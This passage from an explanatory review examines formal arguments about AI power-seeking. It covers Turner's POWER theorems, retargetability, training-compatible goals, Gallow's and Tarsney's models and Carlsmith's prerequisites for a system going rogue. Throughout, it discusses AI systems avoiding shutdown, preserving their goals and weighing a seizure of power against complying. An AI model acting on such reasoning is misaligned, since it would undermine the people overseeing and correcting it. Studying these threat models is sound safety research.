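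Turner and colleagues say that something holds for most reward functions if it never loses such a vote, whichever rewards we start with. The vote counts every permutation equally, whether or not anybody would build a robot with those rewards. If designers reliably give Off a reward of 0.9, shutting down will be optimal for their robots 81% of the time, and the theorem will still be true. In a footnote, they point out that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. They add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

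Under this definition of "most", the theorems show that keeping options open tends to bring more POWER and tends to be optimal. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, then most reward functions favour the action with more futures, at any discount rate. A copy means an exact match once we relabel the states, and few environments are regular enough to contain one. Even our robot's environment doesn't, because the waiting step has no counterpart on the way to Off. Tarsney warns that results which need substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a thesis as general as Bostrom's.

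Their other main result applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It requires only that the places where these agents could end up match. Most reward functions then lead the agent toward the larger set of final destinations. Such an agent will therefore tend to avoid shutdown whenever shutdown is a single permanent state and the agent could settle in several others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

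The proof applies to any single permanent state, not just shutdown. The robot with nine posts is exactly as unlikely to choose to stay at any particular post permanently as it is to choose to be off. Shutdown gets more attention because people care whether they can switch a machine off, and few mind if it doesn't stay at one particular post forever.

An action can also lead to more POWER than another yet be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which a longer route gives access to three places where an agent could settle, and a shortcut gives access to two of them. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the longer route leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the shortcut reaches two of the three places sooner.

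The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. By this definition, everybody has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a version of POWER that considers only the policies an agent would come up with. By that measure, an agent can gain power by learning more about its surroundings.

### Systems that don't maximise reward

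*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents, which matters because real systems are rarely optimal. The result depends on whether a decision procedure is retargetable, which means, roughly, that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

In a simplified example, Pac-Man can die at once, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities for death, the cherry and the apple are 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses death. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes him choose to live. Every assignment of utilities that leads to death has two such variants, and no two of these assignments share a variant, so at least twice as many assignments lead to survival. In general, if each assignment that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n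 variants of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many assignments lead to the larger set.

This argument doesn't require Pac-Man to be good at maximising. It applies to a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It even applies to one that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random, since two of the three outcomes involve survival, but not to one that always chooses death.

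Turner and Tadepalli call survival power-seeking because a living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one. Even a system that picks at random can count as seeking power in this sense, though it isn't acting in order to keep its options. We can therefore predict where a system is likely to end up without knowing what it would do if somebody tried to stop it. Only a system that aims to survive would look for a way around the obstacle.

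It also matters whether the settings apply to actions or outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down a ladder is safe. Most settings will make a system climb down if its rewards attach to where it ends up later, but choose one of the four fatal actions if its rewards attach to the actions themselves. So the restriction to outcomes that separated the chess robot from the robot that only twitches is needed here too. Turner and Tadepalli think systems rewarded only for their actions are less worrying, but also less useful.

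"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" predicts that better training methods will be more retargetable. An older algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards could get it to go further. A later one, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game and can probably learn to reach many different combinations of treasure. Developers want methods that can train a system for almost any task, and that includes tasks where power would help. This gives some reason to expect the theorem to become more relevant as AI improves. But developers don't choose settings at random, and the theorem also counts settings that nobody would choose.

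### From staying on to taking over

A machine can refuse to switch itself off without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a separate model of resource use in 2015. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* calls it the Regional Allocation Model. It divides the world into regions, and an agent spends resources on actions in each of them. Some actions produce more resources, which the agent can use in other regions. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever they are worth more to it than the resources spent collecting them. An agent that does care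 will leave the region alone only if it values the region's present condition more than what it could do with the resources elsewhere.

This is much closer to the original worry, because people might live in the region. But the conclusion depends on the agent caring little about them, and the model gives no reason to expect that.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Turner's theorem. The theorem supports the claim that an AI system would resist being shut down. That claim usually comes late in the argument for catastrophe, as a reply to the objection that we could switch off a system that tried to take over. The theorem doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that the system would try to take over in the first place.

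This slightly understates what the theorem shows. It covers reward functions unrelated to controlling people, and Bostrom lists self-preservation as an instrumental goal in its own right. If the model fitted real systems, the theorem would be evidence for a modest form of Goal Pursuit.

Concluding from this that such agents would cause a catastrophe takes another argument. One possible argument is that an agent has to control everything to keep its options open, since people could otherwise remove them. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He also cites Gallow's argument, from a different model, that disempowering people might itself remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An example from Turner and colleagues also suggests that keeping options open can be harmless. They expect that a robot crossing a room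 will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce what the robot could do later.

Like the broad definition of power that Gallow criticised, POWER needn't come at anyone's expense, and it would be just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the threat would be strangely easy to remove. Suppose we replace the Off state with Dreamland, a set of many states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

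If Dreamland has eight states, for example, and our robot can settle in any of them, it has eight possible dreams and two possible jobs. When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed and the robot barely discounts the future, entering Dreamland has a POWER of 8/9 and is optimal for 80% of reward functions. We get this result without changing what the robot can do in the kitchen or the garden, or teaching it anything about the value of human life.

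Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then they would also have to accept that designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a clever agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply. If all eight dreams always have the same reward, they count as one, and the chance that the robot prefers Dreamland falls from 80% to about 33%.

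But the same question applies to the outcomes of staying on. In the second row of the table, the robot valued the kitchen and the garden equally, and its tendency to avoid shutdown vanished. So the result depends both on how many outcomes there are and on which of them differ in ways the agent cares about. Defenders can reasonably say that the outside world seems to contain more things worth wanting than a dream about sheep. But that is a claim about the goals AI systems are likely to have, which nobody can establish by counting states.

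### Which goals would training produce?

The deepest objection is that counting permutations of an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to have any of them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two values produces somebody who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder, with values of −150 and −500, gives 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them favour a crime. That doesn't give Thorstad a 75% chance of being a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and reasoning, not from a random permutation.

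Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI. He thinks that even with imperfect training and an imperfect ability to learn values, a superintelligent system would conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is more doubtful, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a system that understands what people value and doesn't care. But the objection doesn't depend on this claim, because a count of permutations can't be treated as a probability until someone connects it to how systems actually acquire their goals.

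Krakovna and Kramar (2023) had already tried to supply part of that connection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the system's behaviour in training was optimal.

One example is CoinRun, a game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the system's behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

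Training limits what the rewards can be for states the system has visited, but not for states it has never seen. If a goal is compatible with training, permuting its rewards for unseen states therefore gives another compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar consider a system in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can return to repeatedly. If there are n such states and the system is far-sighted enough, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 90% when n is nine.

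In their model, unlike Turner's, the system collects the reward for shutdown only once, which gives survival a large advantage. If γ is 0.95, a state that gives a reward of 0.1 per step is worth 2 in total, more than a single reward of 0.9 for shutting down. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. A system that expected only negative rewards from every other state might choose to shut down.

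Some of the other assumptions are about training. The system must learn a goal, it must be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training, and it must never have seen the shutdown state. Developers could make the last condition false by including shutdown in the training, although a system might not treat a shutdown in training and a real one as the same state.

The most important assumption is that training picks a goal from the compatible set at random, and because of it the theorem answers only part of Thorstad's objection. Krakovna and Kramar show that good behaviour in training is not enough to rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown later, and that such goals are plentiful in their setting. But CoinRun suggests that training doesn't pick at random. The system could have learned any of a vast number of reward functions that assign arbitrary values to positions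 it hadn't seen, but it learned a simple rule that had always worked, which was to run to the end of the level. To predict how a trained system will treat an off switch, we need to know which simple rules training favours. For example, a system might learn "keep going until the job is finished" or "do what the person in charge asks", and both could fit its training perfectly.

### Turner's change of mind

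Turner came to see the original theorem as a much poorer guide to real systems. In a dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with ours. In May 2023, Turner added a warning to an older post about the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Turner called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it is so unrealistic about what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

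Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards during training adjust a network, and so affect how it will behave in new situations, but don't ensure that it will try to get reward. In CoinRun, the system was rewarded for reaching the coin, but after training it didn't pursue the coin.

So "reward function" can mean either the training signal or whatever the trained system itself values, and neither meaning alone gives us everything we need to apply the theorem to trained systems. Developers do use a training signal, but the system they get may be nothing like an optimal policy for that signal. The theorem does apply to a system that optimally pursues its own values, but we don't know which values are likely, or whether the system has anything that deserves to be called a reward function.

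In his warning, Turner recommends the work on retargetability as more realistic because it doesn't require optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable systems may come to have internal goals, and that different training rewards would produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, changing the rewards could redirect such systems toward outcomes that require power. How often developers would do this by accident depends on the rewards they use and the goals those rewards produce, and the theorem doesn't determine either.

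## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

The theorems about reward-maximising agents apply only to environments with a particular structure. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney have since asked a similar question using the more general tools of decision theory. Each imagines a rational agent, draws its desires at random, and works out which choices those desires would tend to favour. If some choices are favoured whatever the agent wants, we can predict them without knowing its goals.

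Both models test what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, because they concern what an agent would choose, not just what would be useful to it. They also assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they don't cover pseudo-agents or agents with preferential gaps. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an advanced AI would have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw, though he thinks it is reasonable to doubt both. A system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

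### Gallow's random desires

Gallow calls the agent Sia, for "superintelligent agent", and represents its desires by assigning a number to every possible history of the world, including histories in which Sia never exists. Gallow draws the numbers at random under three conditions. Every history's number has the same average. A history's number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. Learning how much Sia likes one history doesn't help us predict how much it likes any other.

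These histories include what Sia itself does. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, and could pause to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. Gallow says we shouldn't rule out that Sia would rather not interrupt its calculations. He therefore treats Sia's choices as "grand world" decisions, in which different actions never lead to exactly the same history, and Sia may care about any of the differences.

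Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions whose expected consequences differ. This is because Sia's desires can be reversed, so that every history scores as far below the average as it used to score above it. The reversed desires are as likely as the original ones, and they reverse every preference between two actions. So if Sia can either seize a power station or write a poem, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

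With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow says there is a bias toward an action if Sia's chance of choosing it from n actions is greater than 1/n. This is a low bar, since an action that Sia would choose 2% of the time from 100 options counts as a bias. Gallow also proves that the chance of any given action is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four. The chance can't be more than 50%, because an action has to beat every other one to be the best, and it beats any particular one only half the time.

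### Three biases

Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. Gallow shows this by also assuming that the numbers for all histories come from the same bell curve. Suppose one action leads to a single history for certain, and each of two others is a coin flip between two histories. The value of a coin flip is the average of two random numbers, and averages tend to be closer to the middle than single numbers. The certain action is therefore more likely than either coin flip to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia chooses it about 36.6% of the time, and each coin flip about 31.7%.

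In general, the spread of an action's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

> Certain action: √(1²) = 1
> Coin flip: √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

If the two gambles had a huge number of equally likely results, their values would hardly vary. Sia would then choose the certain action whenever it liked that one history more than the average history, which is half the time.

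Sia also tends to make choices that let it make more choices later. In a game Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. When there are five prizes and Sia must take the last one if it gets that far, four of its five possible plans begin by waiting. With desires drawn from the bell curve, Sia waits on the first day 80% of the time.

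This calculation treats Sia as a resolute chooser, which picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and makes its first choice accordingly. It reaches the same answer here, but by comparing the first prize with the best of the other four. The first prize is the best of all five only 20% of the time. In other games, the size of the bias can depend on which kind of chooser Sia is.

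The remaining bias is toward preserving its own desires. Suppose Sia will end up with either an apple or a banana, and it can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose the apple. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever fruit it now likes better. So it compares one history (changed desires and an apple) with the better of two others (unchanged desires and either fruit). If the scores it gives the three histories come from the same bell curve, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

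Gallow thinks this mechanism should apply to many other decisions, but not all. He imagines two buttons, each of which makes Sia want only to press the other as often as possible. If Sia now wants to press the left button, the best way to start is to press it, which removes that desire.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to any of its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This argument seems to apply less to the choice between the apple and the banana. Sia still wants the banana when it makes that choice, so arranging to choose an apple is a bad idea by its current desires. The argument is more persuasive for an agent whose goal simply lapses.

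### Why survival and resources are missing

Gallow finds support for only one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, preserving one's goals. He argues that random desires don't favour surviving or gathering resources as such, and that what they do favour can count for or against either one. He doesn't deny that Sia might have good reason to survive or gather resources in a particular situation.

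Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter. If Sia is very disruptive, its survival could also make the future harder to predict. An option that gives Sia more choices later can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven plans, ten of which begin with playing. If Sia were equally likely to choose each plan, it would play the first round 91% of the time.

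This seems absurd only because we assume that Sia wants to survive. Its desires concern the whole history of the world, and Gallow's conditions make it as likely to favour a history in which it dies early as one in which it lives. But the game is unusual because the dangerous option is the one that leads to more choices. With an off switch, staying on usually leaves more choices, since a system that is off makes none. In such cases, the bias Gallow describes toward options that leave more choices for later would favour survival.

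Gallow is similarly cautious about whether any of this would lead Sia to wipe out humanity. A world without people might leave Sia more choices, because it might contain fewer threats, or it might leave fewer, because dealing with other agents forces us to make decisions. A plan to kill everyone could also leave a great deal to chance, since it would depend heavily on how people responded. Even a real bias might be tiny. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

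### Whole plans and first steps

A draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, which he posted online in June 2023, drew an important objection in the comments. Gallow had proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but we mostly want to know how Sia's plan is likely to begin. In Take or Wait, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet she usually waits on the first day. Similarly, nearly all of the best plans could begin by getting better technology, even if no particular plan that begins this way is more likely to be the best than any other plan.

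Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects here. If better technology gives Sia more choices later, Sia is more likely to seek it, because more plans will include it. But those plans may also be less predictable, which reduces that likelihood. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The commenter then described a case in which neither bias applies. Sia makes a million small changes to a world described by 1,000 numbers. It knows exactly what each change will do, and it always has the same number of changes to choose from. If it uses its first move to improve its technology, each later change can be ten times as large. The commenter expected most random desires to favour this first move, but acknowledged that the result depends a little on how we draw the desires.

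Predictions about Sia, an agent whose goals are unknown, may depend quite heavily on whether its likings for different outcomes are independent, as Gallow's conditions require. Suppose Sia can have either of two thermostats with ten settings each. One runs from 20.0 to 20.9 degrees in steps of a tenth, and the other from 2 to 38 degrees in steps of four. If Sia's liking for each temperature is independent of its liking for every other, the thermostats are equally likely to include its favourite. But if Sia doesn't care about tenths of a degree, the first thermostat in effect offers only one setting. If its likings for the widely spaced temperatures are still independent, it will prefer the second thermostat ten times out of eleven.

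Other commenters also objected to the independence condition, because agents will value similar worlds similarly. This seems right about any goal we would recognise as one. Somebody who wants a million paperclips will be nearly as happy with 999,999. So Gallow's result that technology and resources have no advantage as such may depend heavily on an assumption that makes small differences between histories matter as much as large ones. One of these commenters also thought the idea of a random goal was arbitrary, since the only meaningful probabilities are those of actual training producing particular goals.

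### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about how an agent's desires arise. He considers a finite set of at least three final outcomes and draws a utility for each at random. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely assignment and that no assignment is ruled out in advance. He also assumes that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, since it would then have no goals. The utilities don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

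The agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches an outcome. At any point it has various strategies, and each strategy results in a lottery, which gives every outcome a probability. Two positions can therefore differ in which lotteries they make available. Tarsney asks how likely an agent with random goals is to choose one position over another, and defines three grades of instrumental convergence:

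- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power.
- *Strict*: it is more likely to choose that position.
- *Absolute*: it chooses that position with probability 1.

A kind of power gets a grade only if it passes the test for every way of drawing utilities that meets Tarsney's conditions. An agent that values both positions equally picks one at random.

### Four ways to have more power

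Tarsney thinks of power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean several things. In the table, A is the position with more power.

| Power relation | What A offers | Highest grade | Example | How often the agent picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B does, and more | Strict | A: choose red or blue. B: get red | 75% |
| Interiority | B's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Absolute | A: pick one of three prizes to have a 1/2 chance, and the others get 1/4. B: each prize has a 1/3 chance | 100% |
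| Permuted inclusion | More than B, once we swap some outcomes | Weak | See below | 50% |
| Permuted interiority | Room to improve in every direction, once we swap some outcomes | Strict | A: choose red or blue. B: flip a coin between green and yellow | 71% |

In the first example, an agent that prefers blue to red picks A. An agent that prefers red can get it either way, so it picks A half the time. The overall chance of picking A is therefore 75%, assuming the agent never likes two colours equally. In the second example, A lets any agent make its favourite prize more likely, so an agent with any preference will choose A.

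These two relations are hard to satisfy, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. The permuted relations can compare positions that lead to different outcomes, because they depend only on how much control an agent has over outcomes, not on which outcomes it can bring about. Under these relations, a position that lets you choose between tea and coffee gives you as much power as one that lets you choose between juice and milk.

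But extra control doesn't always attract more agents. Suppose B gives red a 1/2 chance, blue 1/3 and green 1/6. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

> Red 1/3, blue 1/2, green 1/6
> Red 1/6, blue 2/3, green 1/6

If we swap red and blue in B, we get the first of these lotteries, so A contains a permuted copy of B plus an extra lottery. Green always has the same chance, so an agent that prefers red to blue will choose B, and one that prefers blue to red will choose A. The extra lottery attracts only agents that would have chosen A anyway, which is why permuted inclusion gets only the weak grade.

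In the last example in the table, choosing the better of two prizes usually beats the average of two others. The 71% figure assumes that utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It is below 100% because some agents like both green and yellow better than either red or blue.

### Is power useful by definition?

A critic could say that these results are true only because of how Tarsney defines power. Gallow makes this complaint about defining power as the cost-free ability to pursue your ends. He points out that cost-free birthday candles and the cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will dance the Macarena.

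Tarsney's relations aren't open to quite the same complaint, because they don't depend on what the agent wants. We can check whether one position offers more lotteries than another without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney accepts that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, but gives two reasons to find them interesting.

One is that they concern more than ties. An agent that gains from interiority will accept a small enough risk to get it. An agent that gains from inclusion may do the same, or it may be indifferent. Neither would accept a risk to move to a position with less power of that kind.

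The other reason is that the relations cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option a dead agent has and usually more. An agent that acquires free information can ignore it and act as it would have done, so it never loses a lottery and may gain some. Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's prospects in every direction, though Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous, since no resource helps with every possible end.

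Gallow also considers defining power as having more options, but denies that more options are always useful. Options take time to think about, so you might reasonably prefer fewer, and having more than other people could make them resent you. In Tarsney's model, these real-life drawbacks would be differences in the final outcomes, so a position with more options that came with resentment would no longer offer every outcome that the position with fewer options did. The definition still holds, but it applies to fewer real choices than we might have hoped.

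### Two positions that no ranking can settle

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that, however we define power, no measure can both give every position a score and correctly predict which of any two positions an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, but four are enough to follow it. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions:

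- *Remove*: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- *Raise*: the agent gives one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

An agent that fears one outcome gives it a utility of 0 and the others 1. If it picks Remove, it can rule out that outcome and be sure of a utility of 1. If it picks Raise, the outcome still has a 1/6 chance of happening, so the agent's expected utility is 5/6. By contrast, an agent that wants one outcome gives it a utility of 1 and the others 0. It has a 1/3 chance of getting that outcome if it picks Remove and a 1/2 chance if it picks Raise.

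| | Remove | Raise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears one outcome | 1 | 5/6 | Remove |
| Wants one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise |

Tarsney's conditions require us to treat the four outcomes alike, but they don't settle whether agents tend to fear one outcome or want one. We could draw utilities so that nearly all agents are close to the kind that fears one outcome, or so that nearly all are close to the kind that wants one. A measure that rates Remove as more powerful gives the wrong prediction for the second population, and one that rates Raise as more powerful gives the wrong prediction for the first. A measure that rates them equal is wrong about both, because neither population is evenly divided.

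One measure that Tarsney considers gives both positions the same score, about 0.65. For every set of outcomes, it finds the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in that set, then averages these probabilities. Raise is better for bringing about a single outcome (1/2 against 1/3), but Remove is better for bringing about any one of three (1 against 5/6), and these differences cancel out. The measure fits the ordinary idea of power quite well, but here it doesn't help predict what either kind of agent will do.

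We can predict more if we assume more about the agent's goals. With four outcomes, an agent picks Remove when the utilities of its two middle outcomes add up to more than those of its best and worst. If utilities are independent, and each is as likely to be a given amount above average as below it, exactly half of all agents will pick Remove. Gallow's conditions are of this kind, so they rule out populations made up mostly of fearful agents. Tarsney's result therefore doesn't apply if we accept Gallow's way of drawing desires, but Tarsney doesn't think ignorance alone justifies conditions that strong.

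This matters because real AI systems could plausibly resemble either agent. A system trained to prevent accidents at a chemical plant might have a goal that almost any outcome without an accident would satisfy, while a system trained to win a competition might have a goal that only one result would satisfy. Both could find power useful, but we would expect them to seek different kinds.

### When almost everything is within reach

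Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about with certainty any outcome it likes. The fearful agent and the agent that wants one outcome disagree about Remove and Raise, but absolute power would guarantee each of them a utility of 1. No expected utility maximiser can do better, whatever its goals. So absolute power belongs at the top of a ranking of positions by power, even though we can't rank every pair of positions.

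We can also work out how much risk each agent would accept to gain absolute power, if failure would leave it with an outcome worth 0. The agent that wants one outcome expects 1/2 from Raise, so it would take the gamble as long as the chance of failure was below 1/2. The fearful agent would accept a chance of failure of up to 1/6 if its only alternative were Raise, but none if it could choose Remove, because Remove would already guarantee what it wanted.

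Real agents can't have complete control over everything. But small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power should be nearly as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney therefore expects it to tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it.

He contrasts this with a world like ours, in which even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power, and pursuing power means giving up things such as a quiet private life. If AI systems live in a world like that, knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal may not help us much to predict what they will do. This resembles Bostrom's view that the case for endless resource acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. The prediction then rests partly on an assumption about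 the agent's situation, so less has to be assumed about its goals.

As Tarsney defines it, even absolute power doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, who all like the same toppings but would meekly go along with any suggestion. Each of them could bring about any result, so each has absolute power. When agents want incompatible things and won't give way, though, one can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

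### How far do Gallow and Tarsney disagree?

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "power" means. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that lead to more choices, but denies that this is a bias toward power in any natural sense. Tarsney counts having a larger set of lotteries to choose from as power, so he would describe much of this bias as power-seeking.

Tarsney and Gallow also appear to disagree about survival, because they mostly compare different things. Tarsney compares an agent dying with it staying alive and being able to bring about at least what would have happened without it. Gallow's Russian roulette compares certain survival with a risky game that offers more choices. None of Tarsney's four relations ranks those two options, because the safe option guarantees a single result and no strategy in the game does. His model therefore makes no prediction about the case Gallow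 uses to show that there is no general bias toward survival.

They differ more seriously over whether an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes. Inclusion requires that it can. In Gallow's grand-world decisions it can't, because each history includes how the agent reached the outcome. Getting red by choosing A and getting red by choosing B are therefore different histories, and the agent might prefer either. If it values the three possible histories independently and in the same way, its chance of choosing A in the first example falls from 75% to 67%, so it is still more likely to choose A than B.

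Tarsney makes a similar point about agents that care about their own actions. Such an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it would never do so, and then no kind of power could earn the absolute grade. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so he suspects that the weaker grades might still apply. This is reasonable when we know nothing about the agent, but less helpful for systems that developers have trained to have the aversion.

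Gallow and Tarsney also draw different lessons from small biases. Gallow is testing Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, and he is right that a slightly raised probability doesn't support it. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. The two views are compatible, but Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is that high, and real AI systems might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

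### Which kind of power should worry people?

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "power" that help explain why such results are hard to apply. Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. If two people are taking the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of this power. Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many possible goals, and it depends on what an observer believes about the agent. Resource control is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, including other people.

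They think an advanced AI with long-term goals would predictably seek goal-robust power. Control over resources matters most for existential risk, but they are much less sure that an AI would seek it, because what makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent is already good at. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous, get rich and pay people to follow them, or write very good insults. Taking over the world and forcing people to follow them would also work, but we can't tell which plan a clever agent would choose without knowing a lot more about the agent.

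Gallow and Tarsney both ask what we can predict when we don't know an agent's goals, so their results are mainly about goal-agnostic power. These results are useful for forecasting, but an AI would choose its plans based on its actual goals, not our uncertainty about them. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but this figure doesn't follow from a theorem.

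Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the question as still open after Gallow's and Tarsney's work. They suggest predicting more by assuming more about an AI's environment, rather than by finding out more about its goals. Gallow found a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires, but he knew of none for the decisions it might face. Cappelen and colleagues describe a possible world where people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their work, and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe there than in a world where people treated AI systems well.

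## When is it rational to pursue power that would be useful?

An agent that knows power would help it still has to decide whether to go after it. That depends on what it can expect from trying and what it can have without trying. Suppose an AI system can either comply, which means carrying on with its work under human control, or try to seize power. Let C be the value it places on complying, S the value of succeeding, F the value of failing, and p the probability of success as the system sees it. An expected utility maximiser will make the attempt when

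> p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

If the system prefers success to failure, this is the same as

> p > (C − F) / (S − F)

We can choose a scale on which success is worth 1 and failure 0. An attempt to gain power is better than complying only if the chance of success is greater than the value of complying. An agent that gets 0.9 by complying needs a chance of success above 90%, and one that gets 0.1 needs a chance above 10%. If complying is worth at least as much as success, the attempt is never better, however likely it is to succeed, even when success would bring near-absolute power.

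### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in the second essay of a 2025 series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The essay lists three sets of prerequisites for an AI system to go rogue, meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

The agency prerequisites concern how the system decides what to do. It must be able to search for plans and judge them by some criteria, and this planning must drive its behaviour. A language model, for example, might be able to plan even though something else produces most of its output. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider at least one plan that involves going rogue. The system running the electricity grid in Carlsmith's earlier report never considered such a plan.

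The motivation prerequisites are that the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and does so over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but have no time to get it by hacking.

The incentive prerequisites are that going rogue is better overall, by the system's own standards, than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Four things affect her choice: how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money (her ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (her inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (her failure aversion). With some invented values,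 we can work out the odds she would need:

| What she is like | Keeps her job | Steals and succeeds | Steals and fails | Odds she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Loves her job | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Hates her job | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Has little use for the money | 60 | 65 | 0 | 92% |
| Hates lying and stealing | 60 | 70 | −30 | 90% |
| Dreads prison | 60 | 100 | −100 | 80% |

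With a 50% chance of getting away with it, she steals only if she hates her job. If lying and stealing bothered her enough to take 40 points off the value of success, she wouldn't steal even if success were certain.

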